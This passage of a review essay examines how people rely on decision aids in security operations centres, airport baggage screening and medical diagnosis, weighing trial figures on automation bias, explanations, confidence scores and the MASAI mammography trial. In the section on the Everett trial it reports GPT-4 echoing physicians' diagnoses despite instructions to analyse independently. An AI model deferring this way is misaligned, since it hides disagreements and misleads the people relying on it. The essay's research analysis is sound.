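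### Right answers without the right reasons

An analyst can catch a wrong verdict only by checking it against the evidence. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, examined how well analysts do this without AI. They gave 12 full-time analysts six real cases from the analysts' own SOC, which serves a company in the German-speaking countries. The cases were several weeks old so that nobody would remember them. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes to decide whether each alarm was true or false and to explain why. The rules prohibited AI, which the SOC did not use.

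The analysts made 60 of the 72 decisions correctly (83%), but gave a technically valid explanation for only 22 of the 72 (31%). The paper's abstract gives 39% for explanations, which does not match its results table. The 83% is less impressive given that four of the six cases were false alarms, so dismissing every case would have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 attempts (79%), the same sensitivity as Bono's control group.

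The gap between how many analysts classified a case correctly and how many could explain it varied greatly. All twelve recognised a routine scan for security weaknesses, and eight explained it correctly, since the scanner had an identifier they could look up. In another case, routine Windows connection checks produced more than 31,000 events in a day. Nine analysts classified this correctly, but only two mentioned the web address that identified the traffic. A third case depended on how the company does business, which the logs did not record. Eleven analysts classified it correctly, but only one could explain why.

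Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the company's device database. The best performers compared several fields of a log and checked them against the database. One of the weakest finished in 18 minutes and was highly confident, but had not looked at the detailed fields. Long experience did not guarantee good explanations, since one analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the poorest.

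Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition, but concede that some may have known their reasons and expressed them badly. The analysts had half an hour for six cases, which left little time to write, and they could not consult colleagues. Even so, the result suggests a problem for any assistant that explains its advice. An analyst who knows from experience that an alarm "feels normal" may often be right, but has little explicit reasoning to compare with a plausible but wrong written explanation.

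Software could instead point analysts to the relevant details and let them decide. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns which kinds of information earlier investigators consulted and suggests them for a new alert. It shows evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending one. Thirteen people who were not security operations centre (SOC) analysts classified intrusions 21% more accurately and 24% faster with it. The assistant learned from simulated investigators because data from real ones is scarce.

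### A comparison with a vendor's support

*Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) reports that AI assistance improved both speed and accuracy in a larger experiment. The 148 participants, who had varying experience of work in security operations centers, investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service and one about failed logins to Microsoft accounts. The researchers randomly assigned them to work by hand or with Dropzone AI, a product that investigates alerts. Its vendor, Dropzone, is a corporate member of the alliance and supported the project, though the alliance states that the company had no influence on the content.

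According to the alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), participants with the product correctly judged whether the case needed further action 97% of the time in the first scenario and 85% in the second, compared with 68% and 63% for those without it. They were also 45% and 61% faster. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports that both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, although about a third of the manual group's conclusions were wrong.

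Two alerts are a tiny sample of the work of a security operations center. If the product is right about both, its users will look accurate even if they only copy its answers. Both alerts were escalated cases, which need a person to confirm a malicious finding, so the experiment provides little evidence about the harmless alerts that fill most of an analyst's day.

The alliance also claims that the product protects analysts from fatigue. From the first scenario to the second, the number of expected steps that participants covered fell by 29% in the manual group and by 16% in the group using the product. But the second scenario may have been harder, and two investigations are much less work than a long shift. Accuracy fell more with the product (12 percentage points) than without it (5 points).

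### Automated alarms in airport screening

Airport screeners have taken part in more careful experiments than SOC analysts. Some advanced systems mark possible explosives on X-ray images and let passengers leave laptops in their bags. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) report in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* that these systems detect 75% to 90% of bombs and wrongly flag 6% to 20% of harmless bags.

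When false alarms are frequent, screeners start to ignore correct alarms too, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, varied the reliability of simulated software for 122 screeners. When the false-alarm rate was 20% and only 30% of alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half the correct alarms on targets that were hard to see. On easier targets, screeners did well alone and the software added little. The positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct, affected how often screeners acted on alarms. The researchers recommend clear instructions for handling alarms whenever this value is below one half. At real checkpoints it is far below one half because very few bags contain a bomb.

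In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022), 100 screeners looked for bombs, guns and knives built into laptops and other electronic devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without bomb-detection software, another saw them in trays with the software, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the software. The software detected 75% of the bombs and wrongly flagged 9% of the other images. It classified 90% of all images correctly, but only about 27% of its alarms were correct because just 4.2% of the images contained a bomb.

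The software helped screeners detect bombs in separate trays. In packed bags, screeners ignored many of its alarms and missed many bombs. They also missed most of the bombs the software had not marked, much as Bono's analysts missed attacks the agent had labelled non-malicious. Screeners can therefore give too little weight to the software's alarms and also rely too much on the absence of an alarm.

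In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, screeners did better at finding bombs the software had not marked. The software again detected 75% of the bombs, but screeners using it found 90% to 93%, so they must have found well over half of those it missed. These were ordinary bombs in ordinary bags, with wires and detonators that a trained screener can recognise, whereas the earlier ones were concealed in electronics. Relying on the software seems to do the most harm when it misses a target that people would struggle to find themselves.

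The 2025 experiment mainly tested how alarms in the wrong place affect screeners. Software that looks only for explosives may mark a harmless object in a bag that also contains a knife. The final sample of 99 screeners judged 534 images each, with 15 seconds per image. Every group saw 32 wrong alarms. In one group, all of these were on harmless bags; in another, all were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in them; and in the third, half were on each kind. Screeners who saw alarms in the wrong place missed about 8% more knives. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was less consistent. One likely reason for the misses is that screeners stop searching after checking the marked area, though the experiment did not track their eye movements.

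Based on these results, Huegli and colleagues recommend a second search of every bag with an alarm, whatever the screener thinks of the alarm. Screeners would still inspect the images for other threats, including images of bags without alarms. Bono's advice is almost the reverse, since it treats the agent's non-malicious verdicts as final and has people examine the alarms.

The airport rule would catch 91 of every 100 attacks on Bono's figures, compared with 70 under Bono's scheme. An agent with 80% sensitivity would catch 80 by itself, and analysts who reviewed its non-malicious verdicts would find another 11. But the rule would require far more work, because most reported emails are harmless and someone would have to read nearly all of them. At airports, screeners already look at every bag, and a second search of a flagged bag takes only a few minutes of a passenger's time.

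### Why people miss rare targets

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), trained radiologists and American airport screeners show the same effect, and it is hard to reduce.

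The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a rare target. Suppose a screener's impression of danger averages 0 for harmless bags and 2.5 for bags with a weapon, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A screener who reports a weapon whenever the impression exceeds 1 misses 7% of weapons and wrongly flags 16% of harmless bags. If the screener raises this cut-off to 2, misses rise to 31% and false alarms fall to 2%, even though the screener can tell the two kinds of bag apart just as well as before.

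Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, confirmed this pattern in 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", while their ability to distinguish targets from harmless items did not reliably change. Professionals did no better than novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller than the reported average. Most of the experiments used target rates of 2% to 5%, far above the rate of real bombs at an airport.

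When targets are rare, a searcher who only wants to make as few mistakes as possible is right to demand more evidence before reporting one. Demanding more evidence is harmful in baggage and cancer screening because a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Feedback can make this shift worse, although it helped people judge machines in the trust experiments described earlier. In the searches that Caruso and colleagues reviewed, feedback after every image was associated with a larger shift towards "absent", probably because it nearly always confirmed that nothing was there. Radiologists and screeners seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may exaggerate the effect in their work.

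Many airports try to counter the problem by projecting pictures of weapons and bombs onto the X-rays of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) explains that this makes targets more frequent and gives screeners feedback on threats they would otherwise almost never see. Even with these images and covert tests, targets appear in only about 2% to 4% of bags.

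*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes a newer explanation, that searchers' minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find. Someone who answers "absent" without looking properly misses more targets and raises fewer false alarms, which can look the same in the data as requiring stronger evidence before reporting a target. The two explanations favour different remedies. Breaks would help with mind wandering, and European rules already require screeners to stop for at least 10 minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. More frequent targets might help under either explanation.

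The rarity of attacks may also account for part of Bono's result. In the control group's queue, one email in five was an attack, and the attacks were placed at random. The aware group saw most of its attacks in the first five emails, and the planted miss was the only attack among the remaining 20. These analysts may have missed it because of the agent's verdict, because attacks had become rare, or because they were tired. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the first explanation from the other two, but Bono doesn't report it.

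The same effect matters for anyone who reviews what software has cleared. As the software improves, fewer real cases remain among the items it clears, and a human reviewer is likely to miss a larger share of them.

### Live work, adaptive attackers and long use

All of these experiments took place outside normal operations. Bono's analysts judged emails from a company they didn't work for, and even the SOC analysts who handled their own company's alarms were doing an exercise. Ndichu and colleagues conclude in their survey that algorithms have advanced faster than their validation in working SOCs. Some proposals have not been tested with people. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* describes a study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners but leaves it to future work because of limited resources and the limits of ethics review. A trial in a live SOC would have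 to randomise alerts or shifts and then find out which closed alerts were attacks, something the SOC itself often doesn't know.

None of the experiments included an attacker who adapted to the software. Bono's emails were fixed before the trial, so their senders could not learn which ones the agent would label non-malicious. A real attacker could send many versions of an email and keep those that get no reaction. The agent's misses would then no longer be a random 20% of attacks, and a company that closes cases without review when the agent labels them non-malicious would not notice the change. Bomb makers could likewise hide bombs where software and screeners both perform worst, such as in electronic devices like those in the 2022 experiment.

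The sessions were also short. Bono's queue took less than an hour, and the 2025 baggage experiment took about 90 minutes including instructions. The analysts in Bono's trial were using the agent for the first time and had been told how accurate it was. After six months, they might have learned which kinds of attack it misses, or they might have stopped opening the emails it labels non-malicious.

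## What teamwork requires, and experiments that change the design

Bono's analysts saw the agent's verdict and a short reason beside each email. The agent could have given the same advice after the analysts reached their own verdicts, or attached the relevant logs to it. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have proposed general requirements for such designs, and experiments have tested some of these design choices.

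### Four requirements for joint work

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a “Team Player” in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) starts from how people coordinate. Partners in a joint task seldom spell out their agreement to work together. They rely on signals, such as acknowledging a message, repeating back what they understood, and showing that they are preparing to act on it. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argues that each party in joint work must be able to predict what the other will do.

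In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) say that designers should build systems from the beginning so that users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and can easily redirect it. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adds shared situation awareness, meaning that people and machines keep the same up-to-date picture of their surroundings, each other's tasks and how well each is performing.

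The table gives examples of features that would meet four of these requirements.

| Requirement | Diagnostic aid | SOC tool |
|---|---|---|
| Each party can predict the other | The same scan always gets the same marks, and the vendor gives notice before an update changes them | A list shows which actions the tool takes alone and which wait for approval |
| The person can redirect the machine | The radiologist can tell the software to ignore a surgical clip and score the image again | The analyst can extend a search to another account or cancel the isolation of a laptop |
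| Both share an understanding of the situation | The software uses the earlier images and patient history that the doctor has | The tool has access to the schedule of maintenance work and hired attack tests |
| The machine signals its limits | A warning appears if the image is blurred or the patient differs from those in the training data | A warning appears if a device has stopped sending logs |

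Some of the systems described earlier fall short on the third requirement. The version of Transpara that ignores earlier mammograms lacks information that the radiologist has, and the university SOC's assistant had no record that students routinely set up tunnels.

The person and the software each need to predict what the other will do, but software usually has little information about what the person is doing. A security operations center tool may interrupt an analyst with a minor alert during an attack. Coordination also takes time. An assistant that restates a request before searching the logs can prevent a wasted search in a long investigation, but doing so for each of several thousand routine alerts would be a nuisance.

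### Tool or teammate?

*Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes the aim of making machines work less like tools and more like teammates. One objection is that software is a tool, and that calling it a teammate misplaces responsibility. Software can't be sued or lose a licence, as a colleague who misreads a scan can, so any responsibility a doctor hands to it falls on nobody, or at best on a vendor who never saw the patient. Calling software a teammate may also encourage people to check its work less, because they normally trust teammates to do their share.

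The National Academies committee concedes that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear", according to a review of its report, *‘Human-AI Teaming’*. The review gives the example of soldiers who have to secure a position while pilots destroy a target. Their aims differ but serve one mission, and if the enemy has already abandoned the target, both groups have to change their aims. A SOC tool trained to close alerts accurately does not understand why the company wants them closed, so the analyst has to notice when closing them no longer serves that purpose.

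The reply is that these requirements concern how a machine behaves and don't change who is responsible. A good tool can also be predictable, easy to redirect and clear about its limits. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Human-AI Teaming*, a summary of the same National Academies report, states that people will need to manage AI carefully, which suggests that AI is not an equal colleague.

This reply seems right about design, but it doesn't justify the word "teammate". A hospital can ask a vendor for all four features without using the word. If the word makes doctors feel less responsible, it does harm and brings no obvious benefit. A trial described below bears on whether people judge worse when they regard responsibility as shared.

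### Whether the physician or the AI goes first

In the GPT-4 trial described earlier, physicians with the model scored about the same as physicians without it, although the model alone did much better than either group. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close this gap by changing how physicians and the model work together. They kept the same written cases, scoring and model, but gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a collaborator.

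The 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour. In the physician-first group, 43 physicians wrote an answer using ordinary references such as Google or PubMed, then pasted the case and their answer into the system. It returned its own diagnoses and a synthesis, which was a table listing where the physician and the system agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. The physicians could then revise their answers. The 27 in the AI-first group pasted in only the case and saw the system's diagnoses before they answered. The synthesis was optional for this group.

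Physicians scored 75% with ordinary references, 82% when they answered first and then used the model, and 85% when the model answered first. The model alone scored 87% (the abstract gives 90%). The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the answers that would most directly affect a patient's care. That difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several secondary outcomes, and its plausible range is 1 to 16 points.

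It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the synthesis, because both groups had access to it. Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design, because unmodified GPT-4 had produced no significant gain in the earlier trial. But only 8% of their physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline also came from the physician-first group's own initial answers, so some of that group's gain may have come from reconsidering the case. After they consulted the model, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

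#### The model's drift towards the physician's view

When the physician answered first, the model's analysis moved towards the physician's answer, an effect nobody had planned. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same trial, reports that the model was instructed to complete an independent analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input". But the model received the case and the physician's answer together.

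After the trial, Everett and colleagues used 58 cases to examine whether being given a physician's diagnoses influenced the model's own. The model's list contained all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them, and 3% of the time when it had been given only the case the physician had worked on. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

Some of this overlap may be legitimate, since a physician can suggest a good diagnosis that the model would otherwise have missed. But when the model repeats the physician's diagnoses, it hides disagreements that could reveal a mistake, and the physician is likely to take the agreement as confirmation. This is an extreme form of the double-counting described earlier, because the model's answer partly consists of the physician's own.

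A better design might withhold the physician's answer from the model until the model has produced its own. A security operations center could likewise have its assistant assess a ticket before reading the analyst's notes. The trial didn't test this design, so it is unknown whether it would raise scores.

#### More deference, similar accuracy

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) also compared the two orders in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, the skin-condition study mentioned earlier. Its 153 primary care physicians each looked at photographs of 12 skin conditions and named up to three possible diagnoses. The physician-first group answered alone and then with the AI system's suggestion. The AI-first group answered with the suggestion and then answered again after it had disappeared from the screen.

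Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but the order seemed to affect deference. Xu and colleagues measured deference by counting physicians who were right only on cases where the AI system was right. When the suggestion came with a written explanation, the share of such physicians was 19 percentage points higher in the AI-first group. The researchers overstate this result when they call it clear evidence for letting the physician go first, because the measure also counts physicians who would have got those cases wrong without advice. Most would have, since physicians' first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without the system.

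The pooled analysis of 52 clinical studies mentioned earlier found a larger benefit when clinicians saw the case and the software's output together than when they judged the case first. This is consistent with the finding on deference, because deferring to software that is much more accurate than the clinician raises average accuracy. The skin system was right in about four cases out of five, so a physician who copied it would have done very well. Deferring does harm when the software is less accurate than its user or has started to fail on a new scanner.

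The physician-first order also gives the hospital a record of unaided verdicts, which side-by-side reading doesn't. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, though, physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference rose to 92 seconds after the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the instructions, some of whom had pasted in the case without their own answer. If people skip giving their own answer in a supervised one-hour session, they will probably skip it in a busy clinic unless the software enforces it.

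### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help people tell good advice from bad, but it can also make all advice more persuasive. Xu and colleagues tested this by asking 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They saw the AI system's prediction in one of four forms. The table shows how much their accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with working without the system.

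| What people saw | When the system was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images that had the same label | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the system was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The system was right on 10 of every 12 images, so written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, written explanations would do better than the prediction alone whenever the system was right more than about 58% of the time. But even when the average result is better, someone with a melanoma could decide not to see a doctor because of a fluent but wrong explanation.

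The written explanations persuaded people partly because of how the researchers produced them. An image classifier made the prediction, and a separate language model then wrote reasons to support it. When the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, the language model described the mole in terms of the standard signs of melanoma. Explanations written this way could give little warning that the prediction was wrong.

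The primary care physicians' results aren't directly comparable because their task was different and harder. They gained most from the prediction alone (about 26 points) and least from written explanations (about 18), though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the physicians' accuracy started at only 11.5%, so it could not fall much. The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the system more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. Even with the system's help, the physicians ranked the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time, so under-reliance reduced their accuracy far more than automation bias did.

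#### Explanations that failed to expose a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations can reveal that a model is using bad reasons. In the study, 457 clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing failure. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. With a biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

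Clinicians were 73% accurate without a model. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a small harm from heat maps to a benefit of about 7 points. When a heat map highlights bone, it is hard for a clinician to infer that the model is estimating the patient's age. This result raises a problem for the FDA's fourth criterion, since clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation may still not recognise that the basis is bad.

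Heat maps have also done little to improve accuracy with ordinary models. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. The AI system's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. For melanoma, explanations based on features that dermatologists already look for increased trust and confidence but not accuracy in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023). A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), did report a gain in accuracy.

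#### Reasoning that the user can check

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than a group that had no AI. A plain answer added 5 points and a ranked list of five diagnoses added 2.5, but both of these gains could be due to chance.

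However, the step-by-step version also gave the correct diagnosis more often, in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the plain answer and 65% for the first item on the ranked list. Its advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues statistically adjusted for this difference in accuracy. It disappeared when they looked only at cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, although this left out many of the cases in which advice could make a difference.

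Radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis with faulty reasoning about 30% of the time whether or not they saw the steps, so the figures don't really support the researchers' suggestion that the steps help radiologists notice the model's errors. The clearest difference was with ranked lists, where they accepted such a diagnosis 80% of the time. Ranking one diagnosis above four others may make it seem more convincing, even though a list of five possibilities ought to encourage an open mind.

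In security, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each sorted 16 simulated alerts with the help of AI recommendations. They were correct 65% of the time with a confidence bar and 71% with a rationale of two or three sentences. They reached 78% with a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the recommendation (for example, the alert would have had lower priority if the source address had not been on a list of known threats). They reached 82% with a display that combined a confidence bar with a rationale they could open, but this was not significantly better than the counterfactual.

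Counterfactuals took the most time and effort, about 21 seconds per alert compared with 17 for a rationale. Novices sometimes accepted rationales uncritically, as the lay people did with written explanations of moles. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment was small and had no group that saw a recommendation without an explanation. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. If most recommendations were right, a style could have scored well just by persuading people to accept more of them.

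### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the simplest way for software to signal its limits, but a poorly calibrated score misleads people. If only 60% of the alerts that a program scores at 90% are real, calibration uses past outcomes to lower that score to 60%. This generally doesn't change the ranking of the alerts, and it adds no new evidence about them. But the analyst can then use the score to weigh the harm of missing a real threat against the harm of acting on a false alarm.

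*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* uses a public set of network records to simulate the possible benefit of calibrating alert scores and choosing a threshold that reflects the harm of each kind of error. It assumes that a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, so an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1/11 (about 9%) probability of being an attack. With one of the two detection models, simulated analysts who escalated only alerts with an uncalibrated score of at least 70% missed 27,509 attacks. With calibrated scores and the 9% threshold, they missed 77, but false alarms rose from 7,681 to 18,007.

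The simulation changed the calibration and the threshold together, and most of the improvement probably came from the much lower threshold. It also assumed that analysts obey the threshold exactly. The proposed display also has a safety rule that escalates alerts scored between 45% and 55% even if they fall below the threshold. This rule had no effect in the simulation because the threshold was 9%, so all of those alerts were already above it.

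Real analysts may not pay much attention to a score. The confidence bar produced the lowest accuracy of the four styles Rajhans tested, and 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked at the details. *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, a study of AI diagnosis, found that a simple picture of how likely each outcome was improved people's opinion of the system. But people can be satisfied with a display that doesn't improve their decisions. An experiment that gave analysts the same alerts with calibrated and uncalibrated scores would show what calibration contributes.

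### Telling people who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu randomly assigned Chinese physicians to four groups that received different messages about responsibility. The analysis covers 96 physicians, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, rated their confidence, and then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons. Physicians could revise their diagnosis if it differed from GPT-5.2's. The last column of the table shows the gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is ideal.

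| Message about responsibility | Final accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| The physician and the AI's developers share responsibility equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| A reminder appears when the physician and the AI disagree | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference, but the reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 points. Physicians who got the reminder revised their diagnoses about as often as the group with equal responsibility, so they apparently chose better when to revise.

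The group with equal responsibility had a much larger confidence gap than the group with no message, though its lower accuracy could be due to chance. The larger gap somewhat supports the objection to calling software a teammate, because people seem to judge their own reliability less accurately when they regard responsibility as shared. But the message concerned the AI's developers, and Liu and Wu didn't test the word "teammate" or measure how responsible the physicians felt. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians thanked the model or praised its thinking, more often when they had answered first, but nobody knows whether this affected their decisions.

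The size of the reminder's effect needs confirmation. Each physician diagnosed ten cases, so a gain of 12.5 points is little more than one extra correct diagnosis per physician, and the participants knew which message they had received. The benefit may also have come entirely from a well-timed prompt to think again, rather than from the mention of responsibility. Liu and Wu warn that people might start to ignore the reminder after repeated use. The reminder also cannot help when the physician and the AI make the same mistake, because it appears only when they disagree.

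### Training, and committing to a view first

Training alone doesn't prevent automation bias, since faulty advice still misled the AI-trained physicians described earlier. That trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. Warnings don't remove the problem either. Everett and colleagues reminded participants that the model could be wrong, but its advice still lowered scores for diagnosis and next steps in 8% of physician-first cases. The online experiments on trust described earlier suggest that practice with immediate feedback may do more than a warning.

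Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer, using features called cognitive forcing functions. For example, a screen can withhold the AI system's answer until the user has entered their own. *To Trust or to Think* reports that these features can reduce over-reliance. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a reader study on skin conditions, cites that paper, and its title indicates that the problem persists with newer models.

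Committing to a view first doesn't guarantee a good final decision. In the trial by Liu and Wu, every physician gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The groups' first diagnoses were about equally accurate, but their final accuracy ranged from 50% to 72%. What happened when a physician and the AI disagreed apparently mattered more than the first commitment.

Some researchers therefore want software to make better use of a user's initial hypothesis by pointing out other conditions to consider, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. Xu and colleagues suggest requesting a second human opinion whenever the AI system's advice substantially changes a physician's assessment. The researchers' experiments did not test either proposal.

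### Which choices have support in each field

Experiments in both medicine and security give modest support for showing people material they can check. Radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning, and security participants did well with counterfactuals and with the evidence that ContextBuddy displayed. However, better advice may explain part of the radiologists' gain, and half of the participants in one security experiment and all of those in the other were not working analysts. Plain written justifications have less support, because inexperienced people in both fields tended to accept them too readily.

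The evidence for asking people to judge first, and for reminding them of their responsibility when they disagree with the software, comes from medicine. Judging first may reduce deference but hasn't raised average accuracy, and only one small trial supports the reminders. Bono and Rajhans didn't vary either one. A SOC that wanted to try these designs would probably have to limit them to severe alerts, because entering a verdict before seeing the software's would add work to every alert.

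There are good theoretical reasons to use calibrated confidence scores, and a simulation favours them, but none of the medical or security experiments discussed here has yet compared them directly with uncalibrated scores. Withholding the physician's answer from the model until the model has produced its own is also untested, although it would be easy to try, since the software would only need to send two pieces of text in a different order.

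## Trials and field studies in hospitals and screening programmes

Trials in working clinics take years, but unlike reader studies they can measure how many cancers doctors find, how many appear later and how many people without cancer are called back. Breast screening has the best evidence of this kind.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI ran at four sites in south-west Sweden, within the national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, about 106,000 women came for screening, and only 172 of them opted out. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the random assignment. A computer assigned each woman's images after the X-ray, either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with the Transpara software.

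Transpara scored each examination in the second group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read the 7.2% with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but these marks stayed hidden until the radiologist switched them on at the end of the reading. The researchers asked the radiologists to recall every woman with a score above 9.8 unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but the radiologists recalled only 39% of these women.

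Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score early. The experiments with rare targets found that people become reluctant to report something they almost never see. A score of 10 means that cancer is much more likely than usual in that examination, and a low score means that it is even less likely than usual. The team hoped that this "beneficial bias" would reduce misses in high-scoring examinations and needless recalls in low-scoring ones.

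| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists using the software did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours, so it doesn't show how much working time a clinic would save.

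The gain in detection was only about 20% among the first 80,000 women, and it could have been due to chance. For the overall gain to reach 29%, the gain among the last 26,000 must have been roughly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved because the radiologists got used to the software and came to trust it as they learned what had happened to the women they recalled. But the last group had only about 150 cancers, too few to rule out luck.

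### Cancers between screenings

Finding more cancers at screening is useful only if they include ones that would have done harm, so the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This is 12% fewer, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with the software was no more than 20% higher, and they narrowly succeeded. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, which the trial did not establish. The same caution applies to the drop in interval cancers of aggressive types, from 59 to 43.

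The rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant, but it also needs careful interpretation. Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have contained about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of the two years doctors had diagnosed 420 in the software group and 355 in the other. Screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Chance may explain part of the remaining difference of 65. The rest were probably slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, or later, or never.

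All of these cancers raise the measured sensitivity, since every cancer found at screening counts as a success. Without the extra 65, the software group's sensitivity would be 273 out of 355, or 77%, and its advantage would shrink from about 7 percentage points to 3. This rough calculation suggests that much of the gain comes from earlier diagnosis rather than from catching cancers that would have surfaced within two years.

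Earlier diagnosis can still save lives, and the types of cancer found give some reason for optimism. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The others were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the low-grade form that is least likely to become dangerous. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

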